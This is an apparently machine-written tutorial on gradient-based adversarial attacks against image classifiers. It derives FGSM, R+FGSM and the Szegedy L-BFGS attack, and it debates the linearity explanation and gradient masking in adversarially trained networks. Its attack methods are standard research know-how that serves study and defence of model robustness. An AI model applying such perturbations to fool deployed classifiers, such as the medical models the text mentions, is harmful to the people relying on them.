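# Gradient-based adversarial attacks and the structure of the examples they produce

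## What an adversarial example is and what it is compared with

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately and slightly altered so that a machine-learning model gives it the wrong label. The best-known case is a photograph of a panda, which the image-recognition network GoogLeNet labelled correctly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed each number that makes up the picture by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet then labelled the picture a gibbon with high confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person.

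Most of the effective attacks are gradient-based, meaning that they compute the slope of the model's error with respect to the input and change the pixels accordingly. An attacker can produce thousands of altered inputs this way, and researchers can study them like any other dataset. They can test whether the altered inputs follow a different distribution from ordinary pictures, or whether the network's internal representations of cats still cluster together. The answers can depend on how terms are defined, so the definitions need care.

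### From pixels to a loss

A classifier is a function that takes a list of pixel intensities *x*, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and computes one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. For example, if three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted label is the class with the largest probability.

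The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the prediction fits the true label *y*. It equals −ln *p*, where *p* is the predicted probability of the true class. The loss is 0.41 if the true class is the one with probability 0.67, and 2.41 if it is the one with probability 0.09.

Training and attacking both use the slope of this loss. Training uses its slope with respect to the weights, called the weight gradient, and changes the weights to lower the loss while the pictures stay fixed. An attack uses the slope with respect to the picture, called the input gradient, and changes the picture while the weights stay fixed. Backpropagation computes both gradients. For example, suppose a model with two classes gives the true one the probability *p* = σ(*w*·*x* + *b*), where *x* is the picture, *w* holds the weights, *b* is a constant and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The derivative of the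 loss, −ln *p*, is (*p* − 1)*x* with respect to the weights and (*p* − 1)*w* with respect to the picture. So a training step adds a small multiple of the picture to the weights, and an attack step subtracts a small multiple of the weights from the picture. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes attacks that raise the loss on the true label as effectively "undoing training", which is a fair description as long as one remembers that the network itself never changes.

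Three image collections recur in this research, and they differ a great deal in size:

- MNIST holds handwritten digits in grey, 28 pixels square, so each input is a list of 784 numbers.
- CIFAR-10 holds small colour pictures in ten classes, 32 pixels square with three colour values per pixel: 3,072 numbers.
- ImageNet, in its usual form, holds photographs in 1,000 classes. A network that takes them at 299 pixels square, such as Inception v3, has 268,203 input numbers.

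### How large a perturbation is

The clean example *x* is the input before the attack, and *x*′ is the altered input. The perturbation is the difference, δ = *x*′ − *x*. Three measures of its size are in common use, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built a separate attack for each. For example, if a grey image of four pixels, *x* = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4), is altered to *x*′ = (0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.6), the perturbation is δ = (0.1, 0, −0.2, 0.2).

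- The L0 norm counts the pixels that changed. Here it is 3.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: √(0.01 + 0 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.3.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, here 0.2.

Researchers call L0 a norm, although it is not a true one because doubling δ leaves it unchanged. An L0 limit allows large changes to a few pixels, while an L-infinity limit allows small changes to every pixel.

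The budget ε is the largest perturbation an attack may use, and interpreting it requires knowing the norm and the dataset. A common L-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, about 0.03. If an attack changes all 3,072 pixel values in an image by that much, the L2 norm of the perturbation is 0.03 × √3,072, or about 1.7. For an ImageNet network that takes 299×299 images, the same L-infinity budget allows an L2 norm of about 16, more than nine times as large, although no pixel value changes by more than before.

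None of the three norms measures what a person would notice, as Carlini and Wagner concede. The norms still matter because calling a label "wrong" assumes that a small perturbation leaves the true label unchanged. That assumption can fail. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) took perturbations that caused a network to label a handwritten 1 as a 7 and multiplied them by increasing factors. They observed that overly large perturbations can change which digit the image shows, in which case the network's answer of "7" is not an error.

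Attacks make most sense on clean examples that the network labels correctly. Carlini and Wagner point out that against a classifier with 80% accuracy, the easiest attack on the 20% of pictures it mislabels is to change nothing. Wiyatno and colleagues add that pushing a mislabeled picture over the nearest class boundary might even correct the label.

### What the attacker knows and what the attacker aims at

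An attacker with white-box access knows the network's architecture and all its weights, which are needed to compute an input gradient directly. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Carlini and Wagner note that this attacker can instead train a substitute network, attack it, and use the resulting examples on the original network, since examples that fool one network often fool another.

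An untargeted attack raises the loss on the true label and accepts any wrong label. A targeted attack lowers the loss on a chosen wrong label *t*. The difference is considerable on ImageNet, which has separate classes for Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, two wolf-like breeds. Wiyatno and colleagues point out that an untargeted attack may succeed by making the model mistake one breed for the other, which is easy and fairly harmless, whereas making it label a dog as an airplane is a stronger result. The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on the target, and Carlini and Wagner report results for a random wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest one.

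The distinction that matters most for the population of examples is about what the attack optimises. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a comparison of about a hundred attack implementations, start from the observation that an attacker would like two things at once, a confident error and a small perturbation, and that each comes at the expense of the other. They sort attacks into two families by how they settle the conflict:

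- A fixed-budget attack maximises the loss at *x* + δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
- A minimum-distance attack minimises ‖δ‖, subject to the label of *x* + δ being wrong.

In both cases *x* + δ must remain a valid picture, with every value between 0 and 1.

A fixed-budget attack keeps raising the loss after the label flips, for as long as its budget and number of steps allow, and often ends deep inside the wrong class. A plain minimum-distance attack ends just beyond the boundary, where the network scores the right and wrong labels almost equally. Examples made by the two attacks from the same clean pictures, against the same network, can therefore differ in how far they lie from the clean data and in how confidently the network mislabels them. A fixed-budget attack can also fail to find a wrong label within ε. Its output is then a perturbed picture that the network still labels correctly, which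 is not an adversarial example. A study that keeps such failures in its sample measures a mixture of adversarial examples and correctly labeled pictures.

Fixed-budget and minimum-distance attacks are also measured differently. For a fixed-budget attack, researchers report the share of pictures on which it succeeds at a given ε; for a minimum-distance attack, they report the mean or median size of the perturbation. The two measures connect only at the median, which equals the budget at which half the attacks would succeed. Running times are hard to compare too. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports timings on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures. Projected gradient descent, a fixed-budget attack, took around 18 hours for a single value of ε. The Carlini-Wagner attack, a minimum-distance attack, took 55 hours, but that one run covered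 every value, so it takes less time in total when four or more values are tested.

### Features, and two ways of grouping them

A network turns pixels into logits by computing a series of intermediate vectors, layer by layer. "Features" here means the last of these vectors. The step from features to logits is linear, so the network can tell the classes apart only if the features already separate them reasonably well.

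Suppose a network has only two features, so that each input can be plotted as a point on a plane. Ten photographs of cats land close to (3, 0) and ten of dogs close to (−3, 0). The network labels everything on the right a cat and everything on the left a dog. This is ideal class structure, in which each class forms a tight group around its own centre, far from the other class.

Suppose an attack perturbs all twenty pictures and succeeds on five from each class, moving five cats near (−3, 0) and five dogs near (3, 0). If we group the points by true label, the attack has destroyed the class structure. Each class is now split between the left and the right, so both class averages are near (0, 0) and every point is about three units from the average of its own class. The structure is almost unchanged if we group the points by predicted label, since there are still ten points around (3, 0) and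 ten around (−3, 0), as tightly clustered as before.

Grouping clean data by true label or by predicted label gives nearly the same result, because an accurate network's predictions are almost always correct, but for adversarial examples the two labels differ by definition. If the attack on the cats and dogs had succeeded on all twenty, both groupings would still show two tight clusters, with the labels swapped. With ten classes, an untargeted attack can make the network classify cats as any of the nine other classes, so examples with the same true label may not form a tight cluster even when every attack succeeds.

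Real networks behave much like the toy example. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked networks trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10. They concluded that the class averages of the attacked pictures formed no meaningful geometric structure when the pictures were grouped by true label. Grouping the pictures by predicted label instead gave averages that pointed in nearly the same directions as those of the clean classes, although their lengths varied. A drawback of grouping by predicted label is that the groups can be unequal in size, because an untargeted attack may send many pictures to one class and none to another.

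Su and colleagues also compared attacked pictures with pictures that had random noise added, with a standard deviation equal to the attack's budget of 8/255. The noise left the class structure almost intact. This comparison is useful because clean data alone cannot show whether an effect comes from the attack or would follow from any disturbance of similar size.

### The discovery in 2013 and its cost

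Gradient-based attacks on older classifiers, such as support vector machines, already existed when Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that deep networks were vulnerable too. This was unexpected because these networks did so well on ordinary test pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues also found it surprising that, on some datasets such as ImageNet, people could not tell the altered picture from the original by eye, and that the same altered picture often fooled networks with other architectures or training data.

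Szegedy's group posed the problem as a targeted, minimum-distance one. Find the *x*′ closest to *x* in the L2 norm that the network labels *t*, with every pixel between 0 and 1. The condition on the label makes this very hard to solve directly, so, as Carlini and Wagner set it out, the group minimised a sum instead:

*c* · ‖*x* − *x*′‖₂² + loss(*x*′, *t*)

The distance term keeps the picture close to the original, and the loss term moves it towards the target label. The constant *c* sets how much the distance term counts relative to the loss term. If *c* is too large, the picture barely changes and keeps its old label, and if *c* is too small, the label changes but the perturbation is larger than necessary. For each value of *c*, the group ran box-constrained L-BFGS, a version of a standard optimisation routine that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients. "Box-constrained"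 means that this version keeps pixel values within their limits. The group then adjusted *c* and ran the routine again, searching for the value that gave the closest adversarial example.

A single example therefore takes a series of optimisations, each with many gradient computations. On a 2015 laptop, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the method needed more than 4 seconds per image against a small MNIST network and more than 50 against a larger CIFAR-10 network. At those rates, making one adversarial copy of each of MNIST's 60,000 training images takes nearly three days, and doing the same for CIFAR-10's 50,000 takes over four weeks. Anyone who trains a network on such copies to try to make it more robust must also keep replacing them, because the weights change during training and the old copies no longer fit the network. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the amount of computation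 as the reason earlier work could not experiment much with adversarial training.

Their own remedy was the fast gradient sign method, which they derived from the view that networks behave almost linearly. It needs one gradient per picture. On the same laptop, it took 20 milliseconds on the MNIST network and 180 on the CIFAR-10 network. However, its perturbations were much larger than those from L-BFGS. With ε just big enough to fool the MNIST network on 90% of the pictures, their average L2 norm was about equal to that of the picture itself, compared with a quarter of the picture's norm for L-BFGS.

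## The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters a picture in a single step. It computes the input gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by the whole budget ε in the direction of that sign:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*)

Here ∇ₓ*L* is the gradient of the loss on the true label. The sign function maps positive numbers to +1, negative numbers to −1, and zero to itself. Discarding the size of each entry doesn't weaken the attack under an L-infinity budget as long as the loss behaves linearly near the picture, even though some pixels affect the loss far more than others.

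### Deriving the step

Write *g* for the input gradient at the clean picture, with one entry *gᵢ* for each of the *n* pixel values. For a small perturbation δ,

*L*(*x* + δ) ≈ *L*(*x*) + *g*₁δ₁ + *g*₂δ₂ + … + *gₙ*δₙ

This linear approximation replaces the curved surface of the loss with a flat, tilted one that touches it at *x*. The attacker cannot change *L*(*x*), so they make the sum as large as possible.

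An L-infinity budget lets each δᵢ take any value from −ε to ε, independently of the other pixels. The attacker can therefore maximise the sum one term at a time. The term *gᵢ*δᵢ is largest at δᵢ = ε if *gᵢ* is positive and at δᵢ = −ε if *gᵢ* is negative. Both cases give δᵢ = ε · sign(*gᵢ*), which makes the term equal to ε|*gᵢ*|. The predicted rise in the loss is then ε‖*g*‖₁, where the L1 norm ‖*g*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of *g*.

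Under an L2 constraint, a large change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the predicted rise in the loss, *g*·δ, is at most ‖*g*‖₂‖δ‖₂, and it reaches that value only when δ points in the same direction as *g*. The best step is therefore ε*g*/‖*g*‖₂, which changes each pixel in proportion to its slope and gives a predicted rise of ε‖*g*‖₂.

If three pixels have gradient (0.6, −0.1, 0.2) and the L-infinity budget is 0.1, the sign step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and the predicted rise in loss is 0.06 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.09. The L2 length of that step is 0.1 × √3, or about 0.173. An L2 attack with that length as its budget would instead use a step of roughly (0.162, −0.027, 0.054). Its predicted rise is larger, about 0.111, but it moves the first pixel by more than the L-infinity budget allows.

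Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, show that for a budget of ε in any L*p* norm, the predicted rise in the loss is ε times the L*q* norm of the gradient, where 1/*p* + 1/*q* = 1. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) calls the L2 version of the attack "Fast Gradient L2". Wiyatno and colleagues list a "Fast Gradient Value" method, which uses the gradient itself instead of its signs.

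### How small changes add up

Suppose a classifier computes a single score *w*·*x* from the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, and every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. To lower the score, an attacker moves each pixel by ε = 0.1 against the sign of its weight. Each change lowers the score by a negligible 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, but all 784 together lower it by 3.92.

If the signs are random instead, every pixel still moves by 0.1 and changes the score by 0.005, but about half of the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they largely cancel. The standard deviation of the total change is 0.005 × √784 = 0.14. The attack therefore changes the score √784 = 28 times as much as random noise of the same size typically does.

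Under the σ function from the previous section, a score of 2 gives the correct class a probability of 0.88. The attack lowers the score to −1.92 and the probability to 0.13, but the noise typically leaves the probability between 0.86 and 0.90. For the noise to flip the label, the sum of the coin flips would have to be more than 14 standard deviations from its average.

Goodfellow and colleagues state the argument in general form. If the image has *n* pixels and the weights have average magnitude *m*, the perturbation shifts the score by ε*mn*. This shift grows with the number of pixels, while the L-infinity norm of the perturbation stays at ε. They compare the effect to "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent picture, because the model responds to a faint signal that matches its weights even though the picture contains much stronger signals.

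### The shape of the perturbation

Almost all of the *n* entries in an FGSM perturbation are exactly ε or −ε, so its L2 length is about ε√*n*. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, that is 0.25 × 28 = 7.0. A digit close to a class boundary moves about as far as one a long way from it, so a set of FGSM examples does not show how much perturbation each picture needed.

The method changes every pixel by exactly ε, with two exceptions. A pixel whose gradient is zero does not change. Wiyatno and colleagues also point out that implementations clip any value that leaves the permitted range, because *x*′ must be a valid picture. Clipping matters more on MNIST than on photographs, because most MNIST pixels are pure black or pure white and can change in only one direction. If half of the signs point out of the range, clipping cancels those changes and the perturbation's length falls from 7.0 to about 4.9.

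### Exact for logistic regression, approximate for deep networks

Logistic regression is the two-class model from the previous section, *p* = σ(*w*·*x* + *b*). Its loss on the true class rises whenever the score for that class falls, so the perturbation that lowers the score most also raises the loss most. FGSM finds this perturbation for any ε, even though the loss is curved, because the score is linear in the pixels. Before clipping, the perturbation lowers the score by exactly ε‖*w*‖₁, the most possible within the budget. It remains optimal after clipping because each pixel still moves as far as it can in the direction that lowers the score.

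The signs of the gradient depend only on the signs of the weights and on the true class, so before clipping, every image of a class receives the same perturbation, and images of the other class receive its negative. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It mislabelled 1.6% of the clean test digits and 99% of the FGSM examples at ε = 0.25.

In a deep network, the gradient changes from one point to the next. Most current networks use units called ReLUs, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. As the picture changes, some units switch on and others switch off, which changes the gradient. FGSM computes the gradient only at *x*, then takes the full step of size ε. The true rise in the loss is the dot product of δ and the average gradient along the path, which can be larger or smaller than ε‖*g*‖₁, or even negative.

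### The 2014 experiments

Goodfellow and colleagues tried FGSM on several kinds of model. The softmax classifier in the table has no hidden layers, so its logits are linear in the pixels. A maxout network is a deep network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. The last column gives the average probability each model assigned to its wrong answers.

| Model | Data | ε | Error on FGSM examples | Average confidence when wrong |
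|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The MNIST ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, which is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all "ink" or "no ink" and that people can still read the altered digits without difficulty. The CIFAR-10 ε of 0.1 applies to images after preprocessing, which gave the pixel values a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so it is not directly comparable with a budget such as 8/255 on ordinary pixel values.

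In the panda example, the change to the picture is invisible. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reports that the network classified the picture as "panda" with 57.7% confidence before the attack and as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after it. According to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, the change applies to the 32-bit numbers that enter the network and is too small to alter the 8-bit version of the picture. If so, saving the attacked picture as an ordinary 8-bit image file would undo the attack.

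A natural objection is that any disturbance of this size might do the same harm. The arithmetic above suggests otherwise, and a 2018 lecture by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, reports that random noise fools a network only a small fraction of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues ran a different control, on training. They trained one maxout network on digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and another on digits with noise drawn evenly from the range −ε to ε. Then they attacked both with FGSM. The error rates were 86.2% and 90.4%, about the same as the 89.4% of the network that had seen no noise at all. A network trained on FGSM examples, by contrast, had an error rate of 17.9% on new ones. Random noise almost never points in the harmful direction, so a network learns little about that direction from it. (The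 17.9% says less about robustness than it seems to, since training on single-step examples can fail in a way that the next section describes.)

The radial basis function (RBF) network behaves differently from the other models in the table. Each RBF unit responds strongly near a stored centre, and its response falls towards zero in every direction away from it. A linear unit instead gives more extreme scores the further an input moves along its weights. The RBF network still mislabelled more than half of the FGSM examples, but with an average confidence of 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. A user who ignored low-confidence answers would have avoided nearly all of the harm. Goodfellow and colleagues concede that such networks generalise poorly. They also tried deeper models with quadratic units, but every version curved enough to resist the attack had high error on its own training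 data. FGSM relies on a linear approximation, which is least accurate for strongly curved models, so the experiment doesn't show whether a better attack could have made the RBF network confidently wrong.

### Does linearity cause adversarial examples?

When Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples in 2013, they suspected that deep networks were too nonlinear, with tiny pockets of wrong answers scattered among the right ones. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed instead that "linear behavior in high-dimensional spaces is sufficient to cause adversarial examples". Engineers prefer networks that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train, but when a linear function has many inputs, small changes to each can add up to a large change in the output.

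"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" supports its linear explanation with evidence beyond the success of the attack. When ε was increased gradually along the FGSM direction for one test digit, the logits changed almost linearly and the wrong labels held over a wide range of ε, which suggests that adversarial examples are not confined to small pockets. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still had an error rate of 91.1% on adversarial examples, which is evidence against the idea that they result from the quirks of individual networks.

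The linear view also suggests that one example can fool several models because they all learn something close to the same linear classifier. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues took FGSM examples made against a maxout network and gave them to the softmax classifier and the RBF network. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier both erred, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks the figure was 54.3%, which is lower but still far above the 11% or so that random choice among nine wrong digits would give. The RBF network therefore shares a good deal with the others, even though it isn't built from linear units.

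#### The case against

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, dispute the argument from dimension. They argue that the clean score *w*·*x* grows with *n* as fast as the shift *w*·δ does, provided that the weights and pixels keep the same distributions, so the ratio of the two, which is what matters, does not change. They enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels, trained a linear classifier at each size, and looked for the L2 perturbation length that made it mislabel 99% of the test digits. The lengths were 4.6 and 31, respectively, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases after dividing by √*n*, so having 51 times as many pixels did not make the classifier any easier to fool.

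They also built a linear problem without any adversarial examples. Both classes consist of 100×100 images whose left half is random noise. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learns to ignore the left half and weight every pixel on the right about equally. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the class boundary, and beyond it the image looks to a person like the other class. The model is perfectly linear and has 10,000 inputs, which should be enough to produce adversarial examples if Goodfellow and colleagues' claim is taken literally.

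Tanay and Griffin doubt that the errors of linear models, where they occur, are the same phenomenon as those of deep networks. The perturbations that fool a linear classifier on 3s and 7s are plainly visible and resemble the average 3 minus the average 7, whereas those that fool GoogLeNet cannot be seen in the picture and have the form of meaningless fine-grained texture. Tanay and Griffin explain adversarial examples by arguing that a class boundary can tilt along directions in which the data hardly vary, until it lies very close to the data, without any loss of accuracy on clean pictures.

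Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linearity of networks directly. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and their method finds every point at which a straight line between two pictures passes from one piece to the next. The line from a clean picture to its FGSM version crossed many pieces, so the networks were not strictly linear around the clean pictures. It typically crossed more pieces than a line of the same length in a random direction. For ordinary networks on one of the two datasets, the median ratio was 1.36, although for about a quarter of the pictures the FGSM line crossed no more pieces than the random one.

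A network could still be nearly linear along a line that crosses many pieces if the pieces all had similar slopes, as Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge. So they compared the gradient at the clean picture, which FGSM uses, with the gradients along the rest of the line. The average error was over 250%. They also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer pieces along such lines than ordinary networks. The robust networks were therefore more linear, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that linearity makes networks vulnerable.

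#### What survives

The argument from dimension still holds in a weaker form. Tanay and Griffin's proviso holds when the weights form a template of the class, as theirs did, because enlarging the picture then increases the clean score and the attack's effect together. If the weights have random signs unrelated to the picture, the clean score grows only as √*n*, for the same reason as the coin-flip noise in the example above. The attack's effect still grows as *n*, so its ratio to the clean score grows as √*n*.

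Networks start training in that second condition, because engineers set the initial weights at random and make them smaller when there are more inputs, typically about 1/√*n*, to keep the output at the same scale. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that Goodfellow and colleagues left this shrinking out. With it included, the attack's effect is ε × *n* × 1/√*n*, or ε√*n*, so vulnerability should grow with the square root of the input dimension rather than the dimension itself. They proved this for a wide class of ReLU networks with random weights, then tested it on trained networks by enlarging CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side. The L1 norm of the gradient grew in proportion to √*n* and the networks became easier to fool, although their accuracy on clean pictures stayed the same. Training the networks to resist attacks weakened the effect of dimension, and enough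 of this training removed it. This fits Tanay and Griffin's result reasonably well, if dimension increases vulnerability through whatever randomness training leaves in the weights.

Calling a network "too linear" conflates how straight its function is with how steep it is. If a function is straight but nearly flat, a small step changes its output very little. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture but different defences, and found that vulnerability followed the average size of the input gradient almost exactly, whichever defence they had used. This suggests that steepness, rather than straightness, makes networks vulnerable. Robust networks can therefore have few linear pieces, because they can be both straighter and flatter. However, the attack budget was only 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the common 8/255. Linear approximations are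 more accurate over shorter distances, so slopes may predict vulnerability less well at the larger budget.

FGSM can work despite a gradient error of 250% because it only needs the loss to keep rising in one direction. The gradient can change a lot in the thousands of other directions without affecting that. Two papers prove that some networks behave this way. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) studies networks with random weights and an output that is positive for one class and negative for the other. It shows that for an input of length √*n*, where *n* is the input dimension, a single step of length about 1 along the gradient is enough to flip the sign. The proof limits how wide the network may be. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu,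 2022) removes that limit and extends the result to fully connected networks with more layers, with a success rate that approaches 100% as *n* grows. Its proof only needs the network to be nearly linear along the gradient, not everywhere around the input.

These theorems apply to untrained networks with random weights, and to steps along the gradient itself instead of its signs. Results for trained networks are much narrower. Montanari and Wu mention one, by another group, for two-layer ReLU networks that classify their training set perfectly. It applies when the number of training examples is at most about √*n*, or 28 images for MNIST-sized inputs.

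Linearity is not enough to produce adversarial examples, as the half-black and half-white images show, and trained networks are not very linear around the images they classify. But steep slopes over many inputs account for a large share of the vulnerability, at least to small perturbations, and they explain why a method as crude as the fast gradient sign method works.

### Why FGSM overstates robustness, and where it is still in use

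A network that resists FGSM may still be vulnerable to other attacks. The perturbations within an L-infinity budget fill a cube with 2ⁿ corners, where n is the number of input dimensions, and FGSM tries only one corner. For a linear score, that corner is the worst point in the cube. For a deep network, there may be worse points at other corners or in the interior that FGSM will not find. The error rate under FGSM is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case error rate within the budget. A network that mislabels 60% of FGSM examples may mislabel nearly all the examples from an attack that recomputes the gradient at each step.

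*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* cites an error rate of around 63–69% on ImageNet for FGSM with ε anywhere from 2 to 32, on a scale where pixel values run to 255. Any perturbation allowed at ε = 2 is also allowed at ε = 32, so a perfect attack could only gain from the larger limit. FGSM gained very little because it has to take the full step, and the gradient at the clean image is a poor guide to the loss that far away.

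The gap is largest when a defence makes the local slope misleading, which is called gradient masking. The network then withstands FGSM even though damaging perturbations remain within the budget. Mądry and colleagues say FGSM is often relatively ineffective at maximising the loss because it relies on the slope at one point to represent the whole neighbourhood. They call its use in attack and defence "heavily discouraged" and recommend projected gradient descent, which takes many smaller steps.

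FGSM is still used, mostly because it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) uses it as the main gradient-based test in a security audit of six medical prediction models, three of which predict deaths in intensive care. The audit also measures privacy leaks, the accuracy of the predicted probabilities and resistance to a gradient-free attack. Eniolade notes that projected gradient descent is substantially stronger, but chooses FGSM as the practical option.

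Two features of this audit make its FGSM score hard to interpret. First, the auditor fits a substitute model to obtain gradients, because some of the audited models are random forests, collections of decision trees that have no useful gradients. If the substitute is a poor match, the attack fails and the audited model gets a good score whether or not it is robust. Second, the "hardened" models were trained on FGSM perturbations, so for them a high score mainly shows resistance to the one attack used in their training.

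## The randomised fast gradient sign method

The randomised fast gradient sign method (R+FGSM) takes a small random step before FGSM's gradient step. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to show that networks trained on single-step examples may resist FGSM only because of gradient masking. The "hardened" medical models in Eniolade's audit were trained on such examples.

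### Two ways to reach a low training loss

Adversarial training aims to lower the worst loss within the budget. For each training picture, an ideal version would find the perturbation within ε that raises the loss most, then adjust the weights to lower the loss at that point. Finding the worst perturbation exactly is impractical, so single-step adversarial training uses the FGSM perturbation instead. It minimises the average over the training pictures of

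*L*(*x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*))

The weights affect this quantity in two ways. They determine the loss at the perturbed picture, but they also determine the gradient, and therefore which perturbed picture the training uses. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a sufficiently flexible network can bring the average close to zero with either of two very different solutions:

- The loss is low everywhere within ε of each picture, so the network is robust.
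- The loss is high somewhere within ε, but the gradient at the clean picture points elsewhere, so the FGSM example lands where the loss is low.

Tramèr and colleagues call the non-robust solution a degenerate minimum and compare it to reward hacking, in which a system does well on its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend. The solution is a form of gradient masking, and training loss can't be used to tell it apart from real robustness because both give a low loss.

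### The attack step by step

R+FGSM takes a random step before computing the gradient, to move out of the region where the gradient is misleading. The size of this step, α, is smaller than the attack's budget, ε.

1. Draw a Gaussian random number for each pixel, keep only its sign, and move the pixel by α in that direction: *x*° = *x* + α · sign(*z*), where *z* is the list of random numbers.
2. Compute the gradient at *x*° and move each pixel by the rest of the budget: *x*′ = *x*° + (ε − α) · sign(∇*L*(*x*°)).

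No pixel moves by more than α + (ε − α) = ε, and the attack needs only one gradient, like FGSM. Tramèr and colleagues set α = ε/2 in their ImageNet tests. (RAND+FGSM, the name used in work on the defence Defense-GAN, is the same attack.)

Taking the sign of the Gaussian noise moves each pixel up or down by the same amount, with equal probability. In an appendix to *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) omit the sign and give the first step as ε/2 times Gaussian noise. That would be a different attack. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so without clipping about 16% of the pixels would end up outside the budget. The error seems confined to the formula, since elsewhere the paper describes R+FGSM perturbations as taking only the values −ε, 0 and ε, which requires the sign.

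Suppose an image has a single pixel, and a network trained on FGSM examples has a small kink in its loss around the pixel's clean value. The loss has slope −5 when the change δ to the pixel is between −0.02 and 0.02, and slope +10 outside that range. Let ε = 0.1 and α = 0.05, and measure the loss relative to its value at δ = 0.

The loss has a slope of −5 at the pixel's clean value, so FGSM darkens the pixel by the full 0.1. The linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.5. The loss actually rises by 0.1 over the first 0.02 and then falls by 0.8 over the remaining 0.08. It ends 0.7 below its starting value, so the attack has improved the network's answer.

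The result of R+FGSM depends on the direction of the random step. If the random step brightens the pixel to δ = 0.05, the slope there is +10, so the gradient step brightens it further to δ = 0.1. The loss rises by 0.7, the largest increase possible within the budget. If the random step darkens the pixel to δ = −0.05, the slope is again +10, so the gradient step returns the pixel to its original value and the loss does not change.

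### The shape of the perturbation

With α = ε/2, each pixel moves by ε/2 in a random direction and by ε/2 along the gradient's sign. If the two moves have the same sign, the pixel changes by ε or −ε, and otherwise they cancel. When the random signs are independent of the gradient's signs, about half of the *n* pixels change, so the perturbation's L2 length is about ε√(*n*/2), or 0.71 times that of an FGSM perturbation. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, this is about 4.9 instead of 7.0, before clipping.

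The random signs and the gradient signs are only approximately independent, because the attack computes the gradient at *x*°, which depends on the random signs. If the loss curves upwards along a pixel's direction, a random step either way shifts the gradient towards the sign of that step. The two steps then have the same sign more often than independence would imply, which makes the perturbation longer.

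R+FGSM is weaker than FGSM on a perfectly linear loss. Its random step does not change the loss on average, so the expected rise is (ε − α)‖*g*‖₁, which is half of FGSM's when α = ε/2. If R+FGSM does better than FGSM on a real network, that network's loss cannot be linear across the perturbation budget.

### Gradient masking on ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues examined an Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on ImageNet with single-step adversarial examples, whose perturbation budgets went up to 16/256. The examples came from Step-LL, a targeted version of FGSM that takes one sign step towards the class with the lowest score.

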